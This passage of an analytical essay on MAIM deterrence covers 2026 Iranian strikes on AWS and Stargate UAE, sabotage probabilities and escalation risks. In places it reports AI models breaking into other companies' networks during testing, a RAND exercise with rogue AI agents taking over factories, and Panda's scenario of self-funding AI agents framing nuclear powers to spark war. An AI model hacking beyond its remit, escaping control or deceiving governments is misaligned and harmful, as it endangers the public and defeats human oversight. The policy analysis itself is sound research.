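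The war that began on 28 February 2026 had not changed the estimate by May. Israel struck several more nuclear facilities, but American forces concentrated on conventional military targets. Some analysts also thought the United States had few important nuclear targets left that it could destroy easily and safely. Iran still had its enriched uranium, which the IAEA believed was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Slattery and colleagues reported that American officials had considered sending ground troops into Isfahan to retrieve it.

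Iran keeps most of the uranium as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), and American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the stock at Isfahan through a narrow opening. Former intelligence and security officials in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) say Iran has also kept advanced centrifuges and expertise. An AI project's model weights are even easier to save than uranium because an engineer can copy them. An attacker could destroy every large data centre a company owned and still leave it with the weights, the most valuable product of its past work.

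Some experts think the delay is longer than American intelligence agencies estimated. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) put it at three to five years. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that the killing of scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". In November 2026 the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai, in an interview for *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), still considered the delay significant but said that Iran had the resources to rebuild. If Albright is right, losing a few key researchers might also set back an AI laboratory more than losing some of its chips. However, AI know-how is more widely shared, and AI systems can increasingly do the work themselves.

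The bombing also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) found that 17 months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency soon after the first strikes, and had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on good information about a rival's project and whose proponents hope that threats will produce more of it.

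Iran's treatment of the red line may be the most useful part of this history for anyone designing threats against AI projects. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran halted its work on a warhead in 2003. Over the next two decades it developed the ability to make a bomb without, as far as American intelligence could tell, deciding to make one. Fear of attack may have been one reason it stopped there. An AI company could likewise stop just short of full automation.

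But stopping short of a bomb did not protect Iran. Davenport notes that neither Israel nor the United States presented evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon before they attacked. The day after the bombing ended, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff called enrichment itself "the redline". The strikes also came shortly before a planned sixth round of talks, and Iran's foreign minister accused the United States of betraying diplomacy. A government that is attacked while holding back has less reason to hold back in future. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (September 2026) suggested that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing. Iraq's reaction in 1981 makes that plausible, but Iran still denies wanting a bomb.

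### Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the new war began, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The drone strikes were the first known deliberate air attacks on data centres, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

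AWS divides each of its regions into several "availability zones", which are groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, customers can continue in the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which was more than the system could handle. Payment companies, several large Emirati banks, and Careem, a taxi and delivery app, reported disruption.

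The drones caused this without having to destroy many computers. AWS described structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from fighting the fires. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers, with others affected, and that the cooling had also failed. Much of the lost computing power, which is what the model of strikes on compute described earlier counts, probably came from machines that had survived but that nobody could power, cool or safely switch on.

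Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The Fars news agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to find out the role such centres played in enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces do use AWS, and Kahn reports that some of their intelligence work on AWS involves Anthropic's Claude. But an Air Force contractor told the news site DefenseScoop that classified work stays in facilities inside the United States, although some contractors' data might have been at the damaged sites. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim.

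RUSI's researchers think it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings were doing any military work. They suggest that Iran also wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, and to make ordinary people feel the war. They do not discuss slowing AI research as a motive, and the targets were general-purpose cloud data centres, not a leading laboratory's training site. The strikes show that a state will attack an American company's data centres and take credit for it. They are weaker evidence about whether a state would strike the United States itself in peacetime, because Iran was already under American and Israeli bombardment and hit smaller countries that hosted American bases.

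### Eighteen companies and Stargate

Iran soon widened its threats from Amazon to other technology companies. The Tasnim news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies around the start of April. One of them, G42, is an Emirati company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) cites CSIS research that found 29 technology facilities in four countries on an expanded Iranian target list.

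It is not entirely clear how far Iran carried out these threats. On 2 April it claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Dubai authorities called this fake news, and a day later reported that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building. Bahrain announced fires at company premises on 1 and 5 April after Iranian attacks, without naming the companies.

On 3 April an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI cluster that G42 was building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. He said in a video that if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy power plants and computing facilities across the region that belonged to companies with American shareholders. The video showed a satellite image of the construction site, with a caption saying that nothing stayed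 hidden from Iran. The site's location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the location shown was correct. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

This is the closest example so far to the kind of threat MAIM describes. Iran identified an AI project, said what would trigger an attack, and had hit similar buildings nearby a month earlier. But it wanted to protect its power plants, and its demand had nothing to do with AI. This was also deterrence by punishment, whereas MAIM relies mainly on denial.

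The threat's effect is also impossible to isolate. Tarre (2026), in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*, found no confirmed attack on the site up to 7 April, when the United States and Iran agreed a truce. But Iran had by then choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. That gave Washington a far stronger reason to negotiate than the risk to one unfinished data centre. The truce did not end the war, which was still going on in September.

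### Six months without recovery

Amazon warned on 3 March that recovery would be "prolonged". w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported a second disruption to the Bahrain region later that month, amid further drone activity. In April the region went completely offline. At the end of April the company said neither the Bahrain nor the UAE region could support customers' applications. It stopped charging for both regions and expected repairs to take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

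Amazon gave up on some of the repairs on 15 September. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the company could no longer restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the UAE. Amazon was still working on the other two zones and planned to replace the damaged equipment in the UAE, but it promised only an update for Bahrain, in early 2027.

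Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its data centres. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon as saying that most had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A laboratory that kept its checkpoints elsewhere would likewise lose little past work to a drone strike. Replacing the computing power would be harder, because a large training run can't move to almost any data centre the way a bank's software can. The laboratory would probably have to take chips away from other uses.

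Amazon's slowness also casts some doubt on the assumption, in the model of strikes on compute, that a victim would rebuild as fast as it could. The company had little reason to hurry back into a war zone when it could serve customers from somewhere safer. It could afford to rebuild, since it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and was announcing new data centres in Louisiana that summer. A government that saw AI as a matter of survival would push much harder than a company deciding whether to return to one of its many markets. Even so, its engineers would have to work under the threat of another attack, and that alone could stretch the repairs from months into years.

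American forces were already bombing Iran when the drones hit Amazon's data centres, so no distinct American response to those attacks stands out. The companies responded mainly by moving work elsewhere. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told the Guardian that data centres in the Middle East might now need missile defences.

### The UAE redesigns its AI campus

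The UAE still aims to build five gigawatts of AI data centres, of which Stargate is the first gigawatt. It had planned to put them all on a single campus of ten square miles, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that officials now expected to spread most of them across the country. They were considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The new designs included interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. This account comes from six unnamed people. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, but that it continually reviewed the project's details for security.

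Foreign investors do not seem to have left the Gulf. Speakers at an industry forum in June said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). The speakers have an interest in saying so, but construction of Stargate's first phase did continue, with some added protection against air attack. Its first 200 megawatts were still due to start running before the end of 2026.

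Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each side stays vulnerable. The UAE's reaction suggests that such an agreement would be hard to keep after even one attack, including one by a country outside the agreement. Reuters could not find out how much the new design would cost or how much time it would add, so the case does not yet test Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that hardening takes too long to be worthwhile. Most of the UAE's campus had not been built, so it could still change where the buildings would go. American and Chinese companies can do the same with their next data centres, but not with the ones they already use.

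## Would a state carry out the threat, and would it be enough?

MAIM works only if the threatening state would carry out the sabotage and the target would stop its project to avoid it. Iran was already at war when it hit Amazon's data centres, but a government at peace would be starting a confrontation if it sabotaged a rival's AI project, and might decide against it. The rival might also expect sabotage and still think superintelligence worth the risk.

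### When governments attack to stop a rival's rise

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether fear of a rival's AI could lead a state to start a war. RAND, an American research organisation, later issued the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

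In Burdette and Demelash's framework, a preventive attack is more likely when a government expects a large shift in power towards a hostile rival, has a method of attack that would work, would lose little by attacking, and thinks conflict is coming anyway. That conflict could be a war, or extreme demands from a rival that has become too strong to refuse.

According to Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the winner's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that has fallen behind can still hope to catch up and has less reason to fight.

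The other conditions seem less likely to hold for the United States and China. In the model of strikes on compute, the delay ranges from one to five years, which may seem too short to justify risking a war. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also met twice in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that neither thinks conflict is certain.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged that the absolute probability of war was low. They also concluded that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a problem for MAIM, which predicts that states that are behind will attack the leader. The four conditions suggest a reason. A state that already has AGI knows what the AGI can do and may have better means of attack, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast against a stronger opponent.

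Whether a state would carry out the threat depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Clark worries that officials ought to know what powerful AI could do, but that convincing them may make an attack more likely. MAIM's supporters face the same problem, because the belief that makes a threat of sabotage credible also makes a government more willing to carry it out.

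Leaders who can't tell how large or how close the danger from AI is may feel more pressure to attack early, but they may also be unwilling to take a great risk, as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out. Lyndon Johnson's advisers chose to wait in 1964, even though they knew far more about what a Chinese bomb could do than anyone knows about superintelligence.

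### Retaliation against the saboteur

A would-be saboteur has to consider that the target can retaliate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND discusses how a country might deter attacks on its AI projects.

Retaliation is a strong deterrent against large attacks. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on American or allied civilians or infrastructure. It did not say whether a data centre would count. Mueller notes that an attacker would need more than a few low-casualty strikes to cripple American AI, so the American nuclear arsenal may strongly discourage an attempt. The same is largely true of China's smaller arsenal.

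Mueller is certain that sufficiently small attacks carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure beforehand where the threshold lies. Covert attacks are especially hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to worry a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The victim would then have to threaten something worse than damage to the saboteur's AI industry, and the saboteur might doubt that the victim would go that far.

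The threat of retaliation most strongly deters the attacks that would hurt an AI project most. A hostile state could corrupt a training run at fairly low risk, but the developers could probably go back to an earlier checkpoint. Destroying dozens of sites might set them back by years, but it would risk war with a nuclear power. Repeated cyberattacks may avoid this problem, since each could be too small to provoke retaliation, though the victim might eventually treat the whole series as one large attack.

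Where a country builds its data centres also affects whether a rival would attack them. Mueller mentions that a government can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, because an attacker would then expect escalation. The remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would save lives in an attack but would also make it easier for a foreign leader to order one.

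Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND response to MAIM, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Self-defence is difficult to argue under international law. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually isn't, and an attack on an unfinished AI system would normally be preventive. The victim would find it easier to justify retaliation, and the saboteur would have to expect it.

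### Unequal means and a shared supply of chips

The United States already pays for armed forces designed to fight China, but a Chinese strike on American data centres is nearly infeasible. A threat from Beijing would therefore depend mainly on hackers and insiders. American leaders might take such a threat seriously and still expect to recover from any sabotage.

The two countries also rely on many of the same chip factories. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those designed by American companies such as Nvidia. Its factories are the most damaging targets in the model of strikes on compute, but if China attacked them, it would cut off part of its own supply and could bring the United States into a war. The United States would lose even more if the factories stopped, and it can restrict China's supply through export controls instead. This shared dependence discourages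 both countries from attacking the factories, though China would have less reason to hold back if it could make comparable chips at home.

China might also prefer to leave American projects alone. Mueller suggests that it could pursue a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies develop AGI first and then trying to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then damage research that China's spies hoped to steal. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt the US government's ability to control and use an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory.

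### Nuclear powers with little AI of their own

A country with no hope of catching up might be more willing to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, or another state with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. Such a country would have little AI of its own to lose in retaliation and a smaller stake in the chip supply, and it could not expect to benefit from following closely behind.

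A nuclear power with a weak economy can still stand up to a richer one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a richer opponent. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose population is 2 per cent of China's. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than China or the United States cares about removing him.

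But Fearon's main argument gives these states less reason to attack. Like other sceptics, he doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable, and he adds that nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, since the other side could use decoys or smuggle bombs in. A nuclear power that hid its weapons well would therefore stay safe from invasion even if a rival had AGI.

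If Fearon is right, the states with the strongest nuclear forces need the threat of sabotage least. North Korea or Pakistan, with smaller arsenals, might be less confident of surviving. They would have more reason to interfere with an American project, but would probably be less able to stop it. They could still threaten to punish the United States in other ways.

### How does Beijing see the danger?

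When MAIM appeared in March 2025, Hendrycks didn't think China had taken notice of the idea. Some official Chinese writing has since expressed much more alarm about AI. The strongest example is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

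jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs also gives reasons for caution. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The journal's website did repeat the warning eleven days later, in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording was probably deliberate.

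The passage covers only half of the case for MAIM, the risk of losing control. It does not mention the other half, the danger that American superintelligence would leave China at Washington's mercy. In July the same website had published a commentary on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). It described a growing view that loss of control is a real risk, and it blamed the United States for letting the market lead while paying too little attention to safety. A government that believes this has reason to want American projects to slow down and to worry about Chinese projects too.

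Chinese commentators sound more relaxed about the balance of power. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) says that the gap with the United States at the frontier keeps narrowing. One piece of evidence is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came fourth of 189 in an independent comparison in the summer of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao doubts AI is bringing economic benefits outside the technology sector. Jiang was responding to an American executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents.

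If Chinese leaders share these views, they do not expect the sudden, lasting shift in power that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attacks. jacquesthibs has a similar impression, that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. This could change quickly. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what MAIM is meant to deter.

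Beijing's public proposals are also evidence against sabotage. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), drawn from the November essay, calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes countries putting their own security above that of others. It recommends building trust through cooperation on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health. An attack on an American laboratory would be hard to reconcile with these positions. But a Party journal is a poor guide to what China's armed forces are planning, and a government may abandon its stated principles in a crisis. Still, Delaney's case for MAIM began with a 70 per cent chance that China would come to expect near-total disempowerment, and these sources give little sign that China expected this by late 2026.

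### How likely must sabotage be?

Even a threat that rivals would carry out may not be enough to make a government stop. A simple calculation shows how strong the threat must be. Let *G* be what the government gains if its AI project succeeds, and *L* what it loses if sabotage stops the project. Both are measured relative to giving up the project voluntarily, which counts as zero. Let *s* be the probability that a rival attempts sabotage and succeeds.

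A government that races gains *G* with probability 1 − *s* and loses *L* with probability *s*. Its expected result is

(1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*.

Racing is worse than stopping when this is below zero, so the government is better off stopping only if

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage costs 10. The probability of effective sabotage then has to exceed 100/110, or about 0.91. Because *s* combines the chance of an attempt with the chance that it works, each would have to be about 95 per cent if the two were equal. The loss needed to deter the same government rises steeply as sabotage becomes less likely to work:

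| Probability of effective sabotage | Loss needed to deter a government that expects to gain 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 11 |
| 0.7 | More than 43 |
| 0.5 | More than 100 |
| 0.3 | More than 233 |
| 0.1 | More than 900 |

For a rough comparison, Delaney's estimates imply a 0.42 chance that China both expects disempowerment and delays American AI by at least six months. At that probability, the loss would have to exceed 138, even if we generously count a six-month delay as stopping the project.

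Several rivals might threaten the same project. If three countries each had an independent 0.3 chance of stopping it, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and a loss of just over 52 would be enough. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because a laboratory that kept out one country's hackers would be more likely to keep out the others.

A state with weak means of sabotage would be drawn towards punishment. If it has only a 0.3 chance of stopping the project, the target's loss from the destruction of the project itself will be far below the 233 needed, so the state has to threaten something else, such as the power grid or the wider economy. But a larger threat is often harder to believe, so a state could keep escalating its threats while its rival took them less seriously. If raising the stakes halved the chance of effective sabotage to 0.15, the necessary loss would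 grow to about 567.

### Does stopping cost as much as being sabotaged?

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat might fail, because a government that halts its AI programme loses essentially what it would lose to an attack. This puts *L* close to zero and the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) close to 1, so the government may as well race unless sabotage is almost certain to work.

This objection is strong against a threat that covers all of a country's AI development, but MAIM is supposed to be narrower. A government that gave up only fully autonomous research would keep its data centres, its commercial models and the income from them, whereas a physical attack could destroy all of these. The objection has more force against mild sabotage. If hackers spoil one training run, the target loses some time and money but keeps most of what it would have kept by stopping.

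The calculation also assumes that a sabotaged project is worth nothing. If the developers can rebuild and still expect half the original gain, sabotage leaves them with 50 minus the damage. A government that expected this would not stop unless the damage exceeded 50, even if it were certain of the attack.

Fear of a rival's progress makes deterrence harder still. Suppose American leaders count being sabotaged as a loss of 10, but count stopping as a loss of 50 because they think it would let China win. Even certain sabotage would not persuade them to stop unless the attack did more damage or they became less afraid of stopping. A threat therefore works better if the state making it is also visibly restraining its own AI development.

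*G* depends partly on how dangerous the target thinks the project is. On 26 September 2026 Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" on AI and compared warnings of disaster to "hoaxes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said the country was leading China "by a lot" and intended to keep it that way. A president who thinks this sees a large gain and little danger in racing. If he came to believe the project might escape control, and this cut the expected gain from 100 to 20, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.67.

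Eight weeks later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This suggests that leaders' views can shift, but neither statement is evidence that Trump feared Chinese sabotage.

### When slowing a rival might be enough

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman and colleagues with a lower standard, arguing that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps working towards superintelligence. Threats could still slow the project and steer it towards safer methods, particularly if they focused on an intelligence recursion.

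Their reply is stronger than it may sound, because a government usually has options between racing at full speed and stopping altogether. Suppose a slower method with people in charge is worth 60, and rivals don't sabotage it. A recursion is worth 100 if it succeeds and −10 if sabotage stops it, which happens with probability *s*. The government prefers the slower method if (1 − *s*) × 100 − 10*s* is less than 60, which is true when *s* exceeds 40/110, or about 0.36. So a threat far too weak to make the government end the programme could still persuade it to switch to the slower method.

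The lower threshold holds only if rivals can tell the two methods apart and are willing to leave the slower one alone. The evidence from Anthropic shows how hard it would be to tell them apart. And if the slower method would also eventually give one country superintelligence, rivals would have the same reason to attack it later. A government that foresaw this would value the slower method at less than 60 and might decide to race after all.

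Slowing a rival by sabotaging it is a different kind of success from deterring it with a threat. The attacker would have to keep finding new ways in and would risk retaliation each time. The delay would be worthwhile if the two sides used it to make AI safer or to negotiate inspections, but a government under attack might use it to move its research somewhere harder to reach.

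## Would sabotage escalate into war?

A long campaign of sabotage gives both governments many chances to misjudge each other. The victim might mistake limited interference for the start of a military attack, blame the wrong country, or retaliate more heavily than the saboteur expected. The saboteur might order a missile strike because it thinks milder methods will soon stop working. A third party that would gain from a clash might also provoke one.

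### Misread intrusions

Whether hackers want to steal from a network or damage it, they start by getting in and hiding. A laboratory that finds Chinese malware on its servers may therefore be unable to tell whether China means to copy its model, corrupt it or shut down the building. MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves next to covert sabotage, so a government that takes MAIM seriously has reason to treat any espionage as possible preparation for sabotage.

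An attack on an AI company can also look like an attack on the American armed forces, which use commercial cloud services. Suppose China disabled a data centre to interrupt a training run, and the outage also cut off software that American commanders near Taiwan relied on. American officials might conclude that China was disrupting their forces before an invasion. A company could reduce this danger by hosting military software and AI research at separate sites, but only if the saboteur knew which sites the military used.

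The main answer to the charge that MAIM would start wars comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who advise each side to learn the other's escalation ladder beforehand. This is sensible, but a government can't publish its whole ladder. If China named the software flaws or the employees it planned to use, the laboratory would fix the flaws and dismiss the employees. China could therefore describe only general kinds of attack, which would not help the victim interpret a particular piece of malware. The two governments may also rank attacks differently. The ladder puts a cyberattack on a power plant below a missile strike on a data centre, but if the power cut killed hospital patients and the missile hit an empty building at night, the victim would probably think the cyberattack was worse.

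### How often do cyberattacks lead to war?

States have been attacking each other's computers for decades, and no war between states is known to have started because of it. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, 2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states fought each other in cyberspace between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the attacks were mild.

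The aftermath of Stuxnet fits this pattern. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and others flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. Many analysts think Iran was retaliating for Stuxnet. The United States later indicted several Iranians over the bank attacks but did not respond with force. It did bomb Iran in 2025, but because of the nuclear programme.

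Public opinion may make restraint easier. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack, even when they thought the two were about equally serious. Leaders can also keep a cyberattack secret while they decide what to do, which is hardly possible after a missile strike.

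This record is reassuring about minor attacks but much less informative about more serious ones, because most of the attacks in it were spying, vandalism or temporary disruption. Hardly any were attempts to stop a project that the victim thought vital to its survival, and Stuxnet, the closest case, was covert and did limited damage.

Sabotage would also have to continue for a long time to cause a long delay, so the total risk of war could be high even if each operation were fairly safe. If, for illustration, each operation had a 1 per cent chance of leading to armed conflict, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 30 operations did so would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

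### Whom would the victim blame?

RAND has tested how American officials might respond to a severe cyberattack from an unknown source. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

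At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players discussed what to recommend, the scenario jumped ahead a week. By then, investigators had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's computers, and had started to take over factories.

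In the first round, the players' recommendations depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

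The players saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards a more aggressive response at the stage when they knew least about the attacker.

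The exercise is better evidence about how officials reason than about how likely war is. Nobody played China, so the players never saw how Beijing would react to an American mobilisation. The attack also killed people across a city, whereas a saboteur might only corrupt a training run. Still, the result is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that MAIM does not need attribution. After sabotage, the victim has to decide whom to punish, and a saboteur that hides its identity may avoid retaliation while another country suffers it.

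### Third parties with something to gain

Strategists call a war between two nuclear powers "catalytic" if a third party deliberately sets it off or makes it worse. The third party is usually a smaller state, an ally that wants its protector to intervene, or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) extends this list to AI agents that can earn enough to pay for their own computing power and keep running without human help. Such an agent would be harder to shut down than a model confined to its developer's data centre.

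An agent of this kind would not need access to nuclear weapons or a wish for nuclear war. In one of Panda's examples, which is close to the situation MAIM describes, two nuclear powers are competing to regulate advanced AI and its computing power, and their efforts begin to threaten the computers the agent runs on. The agent might then see a crisis between them as useful, and could attack one country's networks in a way that implicated the other. In another example, the agent poses as a human analyst who studies a country's missiles from public sources. It does accurate work for years and then, during a crisis, publishes false evidence that the country has moved its warheads forward. Even a government that detected the agent might suspect that a rival was controlling it.

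Panda presents these as possibilities worth studying, not forecasts, and they require AI agents to acquire considerable independence. But a human government could do some of the same things today. A country with a weak AI programme would benefit if the United States and China sabotaged each other's, and it might stage the first attack itself and frame one of them for it. MAIM could make this easier, because if both governments expected sabotage from each other, the country would only have to imitate an attack that the victim already thought likely.

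AI systems could also cause a false accusation by accident. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' networks during internal testing in 2026. If one of the breached companies had been a leading Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that the attack was a testing accident, and under MAIM it would already be expecting American sabotage.

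### The Chinese ship

The headline of Biddle's article in The Intercept refers to a different incident, which Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

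The claim was false. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made it look reliable. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

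CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. It could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responsible answered its questions. One source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction.

It was a serious near miss, but a boarding would not necessarily have led to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, but neither side used force. An armed boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, especially if the crew had resisted.

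The 2026 incident matters for MAIM because it shows how quickly an AI system's mistake can lead to a military operation, although it involved neither sabotage nor an AI project. Intelligence agencies watching for an intelligence recursion would probably use AI to sort through huge amounts of technical material. Officials could discover the mistake about the ship by rechecking the evidence on its cargo. If an AI system wrongly concluded that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research, the mistake would be much harder to discover, since even METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to interpret Anthropic's internal data.

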